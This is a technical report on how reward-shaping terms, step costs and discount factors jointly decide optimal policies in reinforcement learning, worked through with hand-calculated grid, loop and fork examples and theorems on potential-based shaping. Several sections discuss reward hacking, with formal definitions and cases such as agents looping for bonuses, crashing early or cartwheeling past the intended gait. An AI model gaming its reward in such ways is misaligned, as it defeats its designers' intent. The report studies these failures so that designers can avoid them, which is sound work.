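# How reward-shaping terms and discount factors jointly determine optimal behaviour in reinforcement learning

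## Rewards, discounting and shaping: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The designer determines which behaviour counts as best by choosing a reward function, which assigns a number to each event, and a discount factor, which sets how much a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait for it. A change in either can cancel or reverse the effect of a change in the other.

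### A robot on a grid

Knox's 2024 lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use a task small enough to work through by hand. A robot on a grid should reach a goal cell in as few moves as possible. Each cell is a *state*, and the four moves (north, south, east, west) are the *actions*. A *transition* is the passage from one state to the next, and it may involve chance. On a slippery floor, for example, a move east might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. Reaching the goal ends the *episode*, and no reward follows this *termination*. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook, treat termination as entry into a state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward,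 so the same formulas cover tasks that end and tasks that don't.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, a starting state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. If the rewards along a trajectory are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its *return* is

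G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose the robot receives −1 for every move until it reaches the goal. From three moves away, the best return is −3 without discounting (γ = 1) and −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 at γ = 0.9. When chance is involved, we judge a policy π by its expected return, written J(π). An *optimal policy* is one that maximises J(π).

### Ranking policies

Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot in a maze that receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot trains for a while but shows no improvement, because every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, so a quick escape ranks no higher than a slow one. A designer can fix this by discounting future rewards. With γ = 0.9, an escape on move 3 has a return of 0.81 and an escape on move 10 only 0.39. Alternatively, the designer can keep γ = 1 and give the robot a reward of −1 for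 every move.

Charging for each move and discounting both make the shortest certain route optimal, but they can rank uncertain routes differently. Suppose the robot can either escape on move 10 for certain or toss a coin between escaping on move 1 and on move 20. The certain escape is better under the charge per move (−10 against an average of −10.5), while the coin toss is better under discounting (an average of 0.57 against 0.39).

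Knox's two-loop example, which is also an exercise in Sutton and Barto, isolates the discount factor. The agent stands at a junction and goes round one of two loops, each two steps long, over and over. The left loop pays 1 on its first step and 0 on its second. The right loop pays 0 and then 2. Always going left gives a return of

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

and always going right gives 2γ/(1 − γ²). The denominators match, so the comparison comes down to 1 against 2γ. Left is optimal below γ = 0.5 and right is optimal above it. At γ = 0.5 exactly, the *indifference point*, both policies return 4/3.

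If the reward is b instead of 2, going right is optimal when bγ > 1. The pairs (b, γ) that satisfy this inequality make up the *policy region* of going right. At γ = 0.6 and b = 2, the right loop is better, 1.2 against 1. If b falls to 1.5, the left loop is better, because bγ is only 0.9. If γ then rises to 0.7, bγ is 1.05 and the right loop is better again. The optimal direction therefore depends on both b and γ.

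### Three ways to set a horizon

A constant reward of 1 per step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ). This gives the rule of thumb that a discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that if each step lasts 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of 2 seconds.

Discounting can also be interpreted as a chance that the episode ends. If rewards keep their full value but each step has probability 1 − γ of ending the episode, the expected length is the same 1/(1 − γ) steps. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the expected total reward then equals the discounted return. They warn that this interpretation can be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on states or actions,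 as it does for a car that can crash. The 1/(1 − γ) horizon is also only a rough guide. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its value, which is one reason Knox prefers to calculate how long a reward takes to lose nine-tenths of its value.

A simpler option is a time limit, which ends the sum of rewards after T steps and needs no discount factor. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) argues for a time limit in tasks with a known end because it avoids discounting's bias towards early rewards. But the best action then depends on how many steps are left, so that number has to become part of the state. For example, if the two-loop agent has three steps, going right and then left for the last step earns 3, while sticking to either loop earns 2.

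Discounting can also change the ranking of policies when episodes can end early. If success ends the episode, discounting favours early success, sometimes over more probable success. If every episode runs for the same number of steps and gives reward only at the end, discounting multiplies every return by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves both points and shows that, for episodes of at most H steps, a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the distortion in the success probability to ξ or less. With H = 100 and ξ = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.9995, much closer to 1 than the usual 0.99.

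The remaining option is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run, which requires no choice of γ. In the two-loop task, the left loop averages 0.5 and the right loop 1, so the right loop is optimal. The drawback is that one-off events don't affect the long-run average. An agent that wastes a thousand steps before settling into the right loop has the same average as one that goes there directly.

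Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that average reward is the proper objective for tasks that never end. In a finite MDP, some policy achieves the highest discounted return from every state, but a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others. In that case, requiring the highest discounted return in every state does not determine which policy is best.

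### Two discount factors

Some tasks have their own discount factor, for example because money earns interest or machines fail at random. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that in many other tasks, people add one for convenience. Knox therefore distinguishes two discount factors that papers often treat as one. The *problem-side* discount factor is part of the task and defines how to score a policy, and so which policies are optimal. The *algorithmic* discount factor is a setting of the learning algorithm and is never higher than the problem-side one. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithmic discount factor is at most 0.999 and usually at most 0.99.

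The discount factor used to train an agent can differ from the one used to evaluate it without anyone mentioning the difference. On Atari video games, a common benchmark, agents train with discounting but researchers compare them by undiscounted score. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, asks authors to report both discount factors, because otherwise it is unclear which of two agents trained with different discount factors is better.

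Practitioners lower the algorithmic value of γ because it makes learning easier. A learner has to estimate returns from limited, noisy experience, and the estimates get noisier the further ahead it looks. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimated value of one state using the estimate for the next. They proved that lowering γ is equivalent to keeping the original γ and adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. They then generated 1,000 random tasks on a 4 × 4 grid and evaluated the estimates at γ = 0.99. When data were scarce, learning with a lower γ gave clearly smaller errors, and the benefit was greatest when the data covered the states evenly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement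 Learning* (2025) notes that with neural networks, a γ below 1 generally gives more stable results even when the objective has no discounting.

However, the algorithm now works on a different problem. In the two-loop task with a problem-side γ of 0.9 and an algorithmic γ of 0.4, a flawless learner goes left. Its return, discounted at 0.9, is 5.3, whereas going right would have given 9.5.

### Shaping, proxies and hackable rewards

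A reward given only at the goal is *sparse*. An untrained robot wandering at random on a large grid may never reach the goal, and then it has no reward to learn from. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) lists this as one of the two difficulties that motivate its work on reward design. Designers respond by adding *shaping terms*, which are extra rewards for signs of progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward the agent receives as the sum of a true reward and a shaping reward. Both therefore count towards the agent's return.

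On Knox's grid, a natural hint is +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Without discounting, the return is the number of moves towards the goal. A robot that repeatedly steps away and back can therefore collect +1 every two moves forever, whereas a robot that reaches the goal collects nothing more. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it, because a chess program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose games. Potential-based shaping terms provably leave the optimal policies unchanged, but most designers' hints are not potential-based.

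The *true reward* expresses what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is what the agent trains on. *Reward misspecification* occurs when the proxy and its discount factor together don't match the designer's wishes. *Specification gaming*, or *reward hacking*, is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward while defeating its purpose. Knox and colleagues dislike both names because the terms imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function.

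Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* if some two policies π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ is an improvement under the proxy but a loss under the true reward. A tie under either reward doesn't count. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner prefers. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking, although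 it sometimes gives equal reward to outcomes that the owner values differently.

If the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when the two rank all policies identically or one of them ranks no policy above any other. They concede that this definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser test. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and true reward correlate in the situations that policy encounters. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy would. This seems closer to what people mean by hacking, though what counts as hacking then depends on the choice of base policy.

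Skalse and colleagues also hold γ fixed and compare two reward functions under it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) represent the designer's preferences by a reward function and a discount factor together, so on their view a wrong γ can do the same damage as a wrong reward. In the two-loop task, which has a single reward function, J₁ at γ = 0.4 and J₂ at γ = 0.9 rank left and right in opposite orders, as the inequalities above require. Such a reversal is not necessarily harmful by Marklund and colleagues' definition, because they count performance as harmful only when it falls below what would have happened with no agent, and many suboptimal policies do better than that.

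### What is optimal and what a learner finds

These definitions all concern optimal policies or rankings of policies, but learners rarely reach an optimal policy. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

*Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training three learning algorithms to search through candidate solar cells. At γ = 0.99, the average reward per episode stayed near the level of random choice for all three. At γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, all three improved substantially. Better policies evidently existed, but the algorithms failed to find them at γ = 0.99. The paper suggests that a high γ made the effect of each action hard to distinguish in the estimate of everything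 that followed, but does not claim to have shown this.

Failures can also stay hidden until the learner gets better. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, whose reward function had always allowed cartwheeling, though it took a stronger optimiser to find it. The new gait beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

A trained agent may therefore behave badly either because the reward and discount factor rank that behaviour highly or because the learner failed to find something better. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the agent's trajectory with the return of the same trajectory edited to remove the fault and change as little else as possible. If the faulty version scores higher, the reward function probably contains a loophole. If the corrected version scores higher, the learner is the more likely cause.

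## Hand calculations: a goal, a repeatable bonus, a step cost and a discount factor

Suppose a robot stands 10 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. From the same spot it can also walk a 4-step loop that brings it back to where it started and gives a bonus b at the end. The designer might have meant the bonus as a hint, say for passing a checkpoint. Every step on either route also adds a constant reward c, which is negative if steps are penalised. This example and its figures are original to this report. It is small enough to solve exactly, and it shows most of the ways reward terms and discount factors interact.

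### Finishing or looping

Write G for the goal's reward, n for its distance and k for the length of the loop. Going straight to the goal returns

γ^(n−1)·G + c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ),

because the goal reward arrives on step n and the robot receives c on each of the n steps. Looping forever brings b on steps k, 2k, 3k and so on, and c on every step without end:

γ^(k−1)·b/(1 − γ^k) + c/(1 − γ).

Subtracting the c received on the first n steps from both returns leaves the condition for looping to be better:

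γ^(k−1)·b/(1 − γ^k) + c·γ^n/(1 − γ) > γ^(n−1)·G.

The term with c is the reward, positive or negative, that a looping robot keeps receiving after step n, when a robot that went to the goal has stopped.

The robot could also loop a few times and then go to the goal. If it makes m loops first, its return is a weighted average of the two returns above, with weight 1 − γ^(km) on looping forever and γ^(km) on going straight to the goal. A weighted average can't exceed the larger return, so we only need to compare the two pure routes.

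### The largest harmless bonus

Call a bonus harmless if going straight to the goal is still optimal. With c = 0, the largest harmless bonus is

G·γ^(n−k)·(1 − γ^k) = 10γ⁶(1 − γ⁴).

| γ | Largest harmless bonus, c = 0 | Largest harmless bonus, c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 1.99 |
| 0.95 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
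| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Without a step cost, the threshold rises to a peak of 1.86 at γ ≈ 0.88 and then falls towards zero. It rises at first because the goal reward comes six steps after the first bonus and is therefore multiplied by an extra factor of γ⁶, which grows from under 2% at γ = 0.5 to 53% at γ = 0.9. It then falls because a higher γ also makes later rounds of the loop count for more. The endless series of bonuses is worth 1/(1 − γ⁴) times the first bonus, which is 1.07 times at γ = 0.5, 2.9 times at 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99.

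A bonus of 1 is therefore harmless only for γ between about 0.717 and 0.968. At γ = 0.5, looping returns 0.13 and reaching the goal returns 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the goal is better, returning 3.87 against 2.12 for looping. At γ = 0.99, looping is better again, returning 24.6 against 9.1 for the goal. So a designer who sees the robot looping at γ = 0.5 can stop this by raising γ to 0.9, but raising it further to 0.99 brings the looping back.

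*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the term *optimal policy shift* for a change in the optimal policy at some discount factor. One of its proofs compares 0.1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving 0.1 on every step, with γ, the value of a single reward of 1 received after one step. The two values are equal at γ ≈ 0.113 and γ ≈ 0.887, and the single reward is worth more only between these points.

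The largest harmless bonus also depends on the distance to the goal. At γ = 0.9, it drops from 1.83 to 0.22 if the goal is 30 steps away instead of 10, because the goal reward is discounted by a further factor of 0.9²⁰. A bonus that is harmless on a small test grid can therefore keep the robot from ever finishing on a larger one.

The shortest possible loop is a single step. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the goal is worth 10 and an intermediate cell gives a reward of 100 on every visit, with γ = 0.9. The agent can revisit the cell by walking into a wall, so it stays there forever. A reward of b on every step is worth 10b at this discount factor, so any bonus above 1 would have been enough to keep it there.

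### Two bonuses and a step cost

Suppose γ is fixed at 0.9 and two designers each add a bonus of 1 at the end of the same loop. With only one bonus, looping returns 2.12 and going to the goal returns 3.87, so the robot still goes to the goal, and testing either bonus alone would show nothing wrong. With both bonuses, looping returns 4.24, and the robot never goes to the goal.

A step cost can fix this. With c = −0.2, looping returns 2.24 and going to the goal returns 2.57, so the pair of bonuses no longer makes looping the better choice. Any step cost above about 0.105 is enough. Both routes incur the cost, but a robot that reaches the goal stops incurring it after 10 steps.

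With a step cost, the threshold also no longer falls to zero as γ approaches 1. At c = −0.1, the step costs in one round of the loop add up to 0.4 before discounting, which is the limit that the last column of the table approaches. A robot with a very long horizon therefore loses on every round if the bonus is below 0.4, and it has no reason to stay. With a short horizon, a smaller bonus can still keep the robot in the loop. At γ = 0.5, a bonus of 0.2 is enough, because almost all of the step cost it would save by finishing lies too far in the future.

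Another fix is to subtract the bonus when the robot walks away from the checkpoint. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that an undiscounted reward for progress sums to zero around every loop if and only if it is a difference of potentials, the form that potential-based shaping uses.

Designers can also stop the robot from farming a bonus by giving it only once per episode, but the bonus may still lead the robot to take a longer route. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze of locked doors, with 2 points for each key picked up and each door opened. At γ = 0.9 and with 10 points for the goal, the trained agent took a 24-step route that collected 12 points in bonuses. With 1,000 points for the goal, it took the shortest route, which has 12 steps and passes fewer doors. The route changed because arriving on step 24 instead of step 12 reduces the discounted value of a 1,000-point goal by 225, but reduces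 that of a 10-point goal by only 2.25, which a few extra bonuses can outweigh.

### A time limit in place of discounting

If the loop example, with the goal 10 steps away, has a limit of 100 steps instead of discounting, a robot that always loops completes 25 rounds. With no step cost, it earns 25b, while going to the goal earns 10, so looping earns more when b is above 0.4. With c = −0.1, looping earns 25b − 10 and going straight to the goal earns 9, which raises the threshold to 0.76.

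These thresholds apply to a robot that can't observe how many steps remain and always makes the same choice at the junction. A robot that can observe this can do better by going round 22 times, which takes 88 steps, and still reaching the goal on step 98. At b = 0.5 and c = −0.1, this returns 11.2, compared with 9 for going straight to the goal and 2.5 for looping until time runs out. For such a robot, going straight to the goal is optimal only if each round reduces the total reward. With the step cost, this happens when b is below 0.4, but without the step cost it doesn't happen for any positive bonus.

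Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The robot reaches the goal, but 88 steps late. A designer who checks only whether episodes end in success would not notice the delay.

### When crashing is optimal

The step cost has helped so far because the only event that ended the episode was one the designer wanted. Suppose instead that the goal is worth 10 but lies 30 steps away, each step costs 1, and the robot can end the episode on its first step by driving into a wall, for a penalty of P. Without discounting, going to the goal returns 10 − 30 = −20 and crashing returns −1 − P, so crashing is optimal if P is below 19. At γ = 0.9, going to the goal returns −9.1, and crashing is optimal if P is below about 8.1.

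The same reward function can make a robot drive to the goal from some starting points and crash from others. With a penalty of 5 and no discounting, the robot drives to the goal from up to 15 steps away, is indifferent at 16 and crashes from anywhere further out. A designer who tests it only within 15 steps of the goal won't see it crash.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) also warns that a time penalty encourages the agent to fail quickly when failure ends the episode. Something like this may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), in which Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it could not observe. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and an arm trained without any reward for keeping its distance came to collide every time. Hao does not identify the cause, but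 the collision penalty was only 0.2, the same as the step cost of 0.05 over four steps, and every step also carried a penalty for the remaining distance to the target. At Hao's γ of 0.99, the discounted step cost alone adds up to 3.2 over a full episode of 100 steps. An arm that had not yet learned to reach the target would therefore have done much better by crashing early than by wandering until time ran out. Crashing was probably not the optimal policy, since success earned a reward of 5, but better than anything the arm had found by then.

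Hao then let episodes continue after a collision, with a penalty for every step spent inside a pillar. The arm learned to reach the target, but its average clearance from the pillars was only 9.6 mm. The step cost favours a short path, and the collision penalty is zero whether the clearance is 1 mm or 5 cm. Raising the penalty fifty-fold, to 10, increased the average clearance to only 17.3 mm, and the increase was uneven across training runs. Adding a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar increased it to 47.9 mm, but made the path about 19% longer.

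### Adding a constant to every reward

A step cost is a constant added to every reward, so its effect on endings follows from a general rule. On a trajectory of L steps, a constant c adds

c + cγ + … + cγ^(L−1) = c/(1 − γ) − γ^(L−1)·cγ/(1 − γ).

The term c/(1 − γ) is the same for every trajectory, so it can't affect which one is best. The remaining term has the same effect as subtracting cγ/(1 − γ) from the reward on the last step. If an episode never ends, nothing is subtracted. So adding c to every reward ranks policies in the same way as subtracting cγ/(1 − γ) from only the last reward of each episode that ends.

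For a step cost of 1 at γ = 0.9, this charge is −9, which is equivalent to a bonus of 9 for ending the episode in any way. The goal is then effectively worth 19, and a crash is worth 9 − P. Discounted over 30 steps, the 19 shrinks to 0.9, and setting 9 − P equal to 0.9 gives the threshold of P = 8.1 again.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because each gains the same amount. Knox notes that this condition holds for tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps, but not for typical tasks in which reaching a goal or failing ends the episode. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy.

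*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a grid where each step to the goal gives a reward of −1. Adding 2 to every reward turns the −1 into +1, and every optimal policy then avoids the goal. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a more general result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Death, like any other termination, ends all reward. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

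Adding a constant to every reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged even when episodes differ in length. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Exam Prep 4 Solutions* has a grid with exits worth 100 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, where adding 1 to every reward does not change the optimal policy. By the rule above, this shift is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for exiting, which is small compared with 100. At γ = 0.99 the penalty would be 99, and above about 0.9901 the agent would never exit. The optimal policy is guaranteed to stay the same only when episodes have equal lengths. Otherwise, whether it changes depends on the size of the constant and on γ.

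Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They observe that adding a constant c to the reward is potential-based shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. Such shaping preserves the optimal policy only if the potential is zero where the episode ends, and this condition fails if c is also added on the last step.

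*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a paper on simulated movement tasks, argues that researchers have not sufficiently stressed the danger of combining early termination with negative rewards. It explains that designers can add a penalty for termination or an *alive bonus*, a reward for every step on which the agent has not failed. But an alive bonus is itself a constant shift in reward, and it can be too large. If the robot is 30 steps from its goal, with a step cost of 1, no crash penalty and γ = 0.99, it crashes at once when the alive bonus is below about 0.70. When the bonus is above about 1.10, the robot wanders forever, because staying alive yields more reward than reaching the goal. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers that upper limit to about 1.01.

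Zhai and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in the game Pacman, where the agent has to eat every food pellet before a ghost catches it. The agent received 10 for winning, −10 for losing and 1 for each pellet. After 2,500 training episodes, it won 98.4% of games. When it also received 1 for every move it survived, it won 12.9%. They report that it focused on dodging the ghost and was eventually caught. The win rate was still rising when training stopped, so we can't tell from this experiment whether dodging was optimal or only easier to learn. Dodging could be optimal if Pacman can evade the ghost indefinitely, because above γ ≈ 0.917 surviving forever is worth more than the last pellet and the win together.

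The constant causes a further problem when a program learns the reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The standard model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant raises both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that the data then can't identify the constant, even though it may determine whether the agent should finish its task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes treating each finished episode as continuing forever with zero reward. Clips that run past the end then contain steps whose reward is known, which fixes the zero point.

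An algorithm with this kind of bias can look successful if it is tested only on a task that favours the bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose it. In both tasks, the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to end episodes early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, and an algorithm that tends to prolong them does the reverse.

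### The same branch at low and high discount factors

In the loop example, the optimum switches twice because the bonuses never stop. An endless stream of reward isn't necessary for this, as Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, show with a fork that has only a few rewards. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is

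50γ − 50γ².

Setting this equal to 10 gives γ = (1 ± √0.2)/2, or about 0.276 and 0.724. The right branch is optimal between these values, and the left branch is optimal outside this range. At γ = 0.1, the 50 is worth only 5, less than the immediate 10 on the left, and the loss that follows reduces the right branch's return to 4.5. At γ = 0.5, the 50 is worth 25 and the loss 12.5, for a return of 12.5. At γ = 0.9, the 50 is worth 45, but the loss is 40.5, so the return is again 4.5.

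If the −50 stands for real damage, the designer wants the agent to take the left branch. An agent trained at γ = 0.1 does this, but only because it ignores the reward of 50; it doesn't foresee the damage. Raising γ to 0.5 to make the agent more far-sighted sends it into the hazard.

In Samiei and colleagues' second fork, the optimal branch switches only once as γ increases. The left branch again gives an immediate reward of 10, and the returns they list for the right branch match 200γ⁴, a reward of 200 four steps later. They compute the returns at intervals of 0.1 and put the switch at γ = 0.5, but solving 200γ⁴ = 10 gives about 0.473. At γ = 0.48, the right branch already has the higher return, 10.6 compared with 10. A grid of trial values can locate an indifference point only to within the grid spacing, and it can miss a narrow policy region. This matters more in larger tasks, where there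 is no short formula to solve and a computer has to search for the switches.

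## Theorems on shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

In the loop example, a bonus of 1 was harmless at some discount factors and kept the robot from finishing at others. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of shaping terms that leave the optimal policy unchanged in any environment, as long as they use the agent's discount factor.

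### The theorem and its proof

The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. It might estimate how promising the state is, but any bounded function will do. On each transition from s to s′, the agent receives the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that the policies that are optimal with this term are exactly those that are optimal without it. To see why, add up the discounted shaping terms over the first T steps of a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

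[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

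If the junction in the loop example has a potential of 5 and γ is 0.9, one round of the four-step loop changes the robot's return by 0.9⁴ × 5 − 5 = −1.72, whatever the potentials of the cells in between. Looping forever changes it by −5 in total. A robot that goes to the goal also loses 5 if the potential is zero once the episode has ended, so no choice of potentials can make the loop more attractive relative to the goal.

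Klassen (2016) gives a state-by-state proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any policy, so a policy 0.1 short of the optimum is still 0.1 short after shaping. This is useful in practice because learners rarely reach the optimum. For the undiscounted case, Klassen adds the condition that every policy eventually reaches an end state after which there is no further reward.

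### What the necessity result says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping term is not potential-based, it changes the optimal policy for some combination of transition probabilities and original reward. Parr (2024) restates this result in the lecture slides *Shaping*.

A term that is not potential-based can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular task. The loop bonus of 1, for example, is not potential-based but does not change the optimal policy at γ = 0.9. A designer who knows the task well enough to work this out can use the bonus. The converse only rules out a guarantee that holds without such knowledge.

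The 1999 proof assumes that nothing is known about the environment, so its counterexample may be one in which the agent jumps between distant states. Designers usually know more than that. On a grid, they may be unsure where the walls are but certain that the robot can't teleport. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) closed most of this gap by fixing a list of transitions that might be possible and requiring the shaping term to be safe in every environment consistent with the list. Potential-based terms are still the only safe ones, provided that whenever a state might lead to two different next states, one action might lead to the first and a different action to the second. An ordinary grid meets this condition.

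A designer who knows the transition probabilities can add more kinds of shaping terms without changing the optimal policy. For example, when a robot on a slippery floor tries to move east, its reward can depend on the cell where it lands. The designer can raise the reward for one landing cell and lower it for another without changing any policy's expected return, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, this kind of redistribution across landing states, and multiplication by a positive number.

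The designer can change the rewards in even more ways if only the optimal policies must be preserved, and not the ranking of the other policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. In effect, the designer can assign any value to each state and then set the rewards so that optimal actions attain that value and all other actions fall short of it. But to do this, the designer must already know which actions are optimal, and so has little need to train an agent.

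### Safe and unsafe terms in the same reward

If two shaping terms are potential-based, with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂, their sum is potential-based with potential Φ₁ + Φ₂. Designers can therefore add any number of such terms, at any weights, without changing the optimal policy. Ordinary bonuses don't have this guarantee. At γ = 0.9, each of the two loop bonuses was harmless alone, but both together kept the robot from the goal.

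If a designer also adds a term U that is not potential-based, the theorem implies that the original reward plus U has the same optimal policies with or without the potential-based terms. Those terms therefore can't repair or worsen any damage from U. If even one of ten shaping terms is not potential-based, the guarantee is lost, but a designer checking the reward only has to examine that term.

Two shaping terms that are unsafe separately can also be safe together. Without discounting, neither a reward of +1 for each move towards the goal nor a penalty of −1 for each move away from it is potential-based, but their sum is, with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. If a designer deletes the penalty because it looks redundant, the robot can again collect rewards forever by stepping back and forth.

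### Shaping with one discount factor and learning with another

The cancellation in the proof works only if the γ in the shaping term equals the agent's own. Suppose the designer writes the term with γ′ while the agent discounts by γ. Then

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′).

The term in square brackets does not change the optimal policy. The agent therefore behaves as if it received an extra (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) on every step, which rewards it for being in states with high potential.

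The most common version of this mistake is probably setting γ′ = 1, which makes the shaping term the plain difference in potential. Parr remarks that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out. For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is next to a goal worth 1. The potential is 2 in the agent's current state and 0 after termination. The agent can enter the goal or wait, and waiting gives no environment reward.

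| Reward | Return for entering the goal | Return for waiting forever |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1 | 0 |
| Shaping with γ′ = 0.9 | −1 | −2 |
| Shaping with γ′ = 1 | −1 | 0 |

With matched discounting, each step of waiting adds a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and the discounted sum over an endless wait is −2. Shaping therefore lowers the returns from waiting and from entering the goal by the same amount, 2, and the agent still enters the goal. With the plain difference, waiting adds no shaping reward because the potential does not change, while entering the goal earns a reward of 1 but loses a potential of 2. The agent therefore waits forever at every γ below 1.

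A much smaller mismatch can have the same effect. If the goal is worth G, waiting is better when

(γ′ − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) > G.

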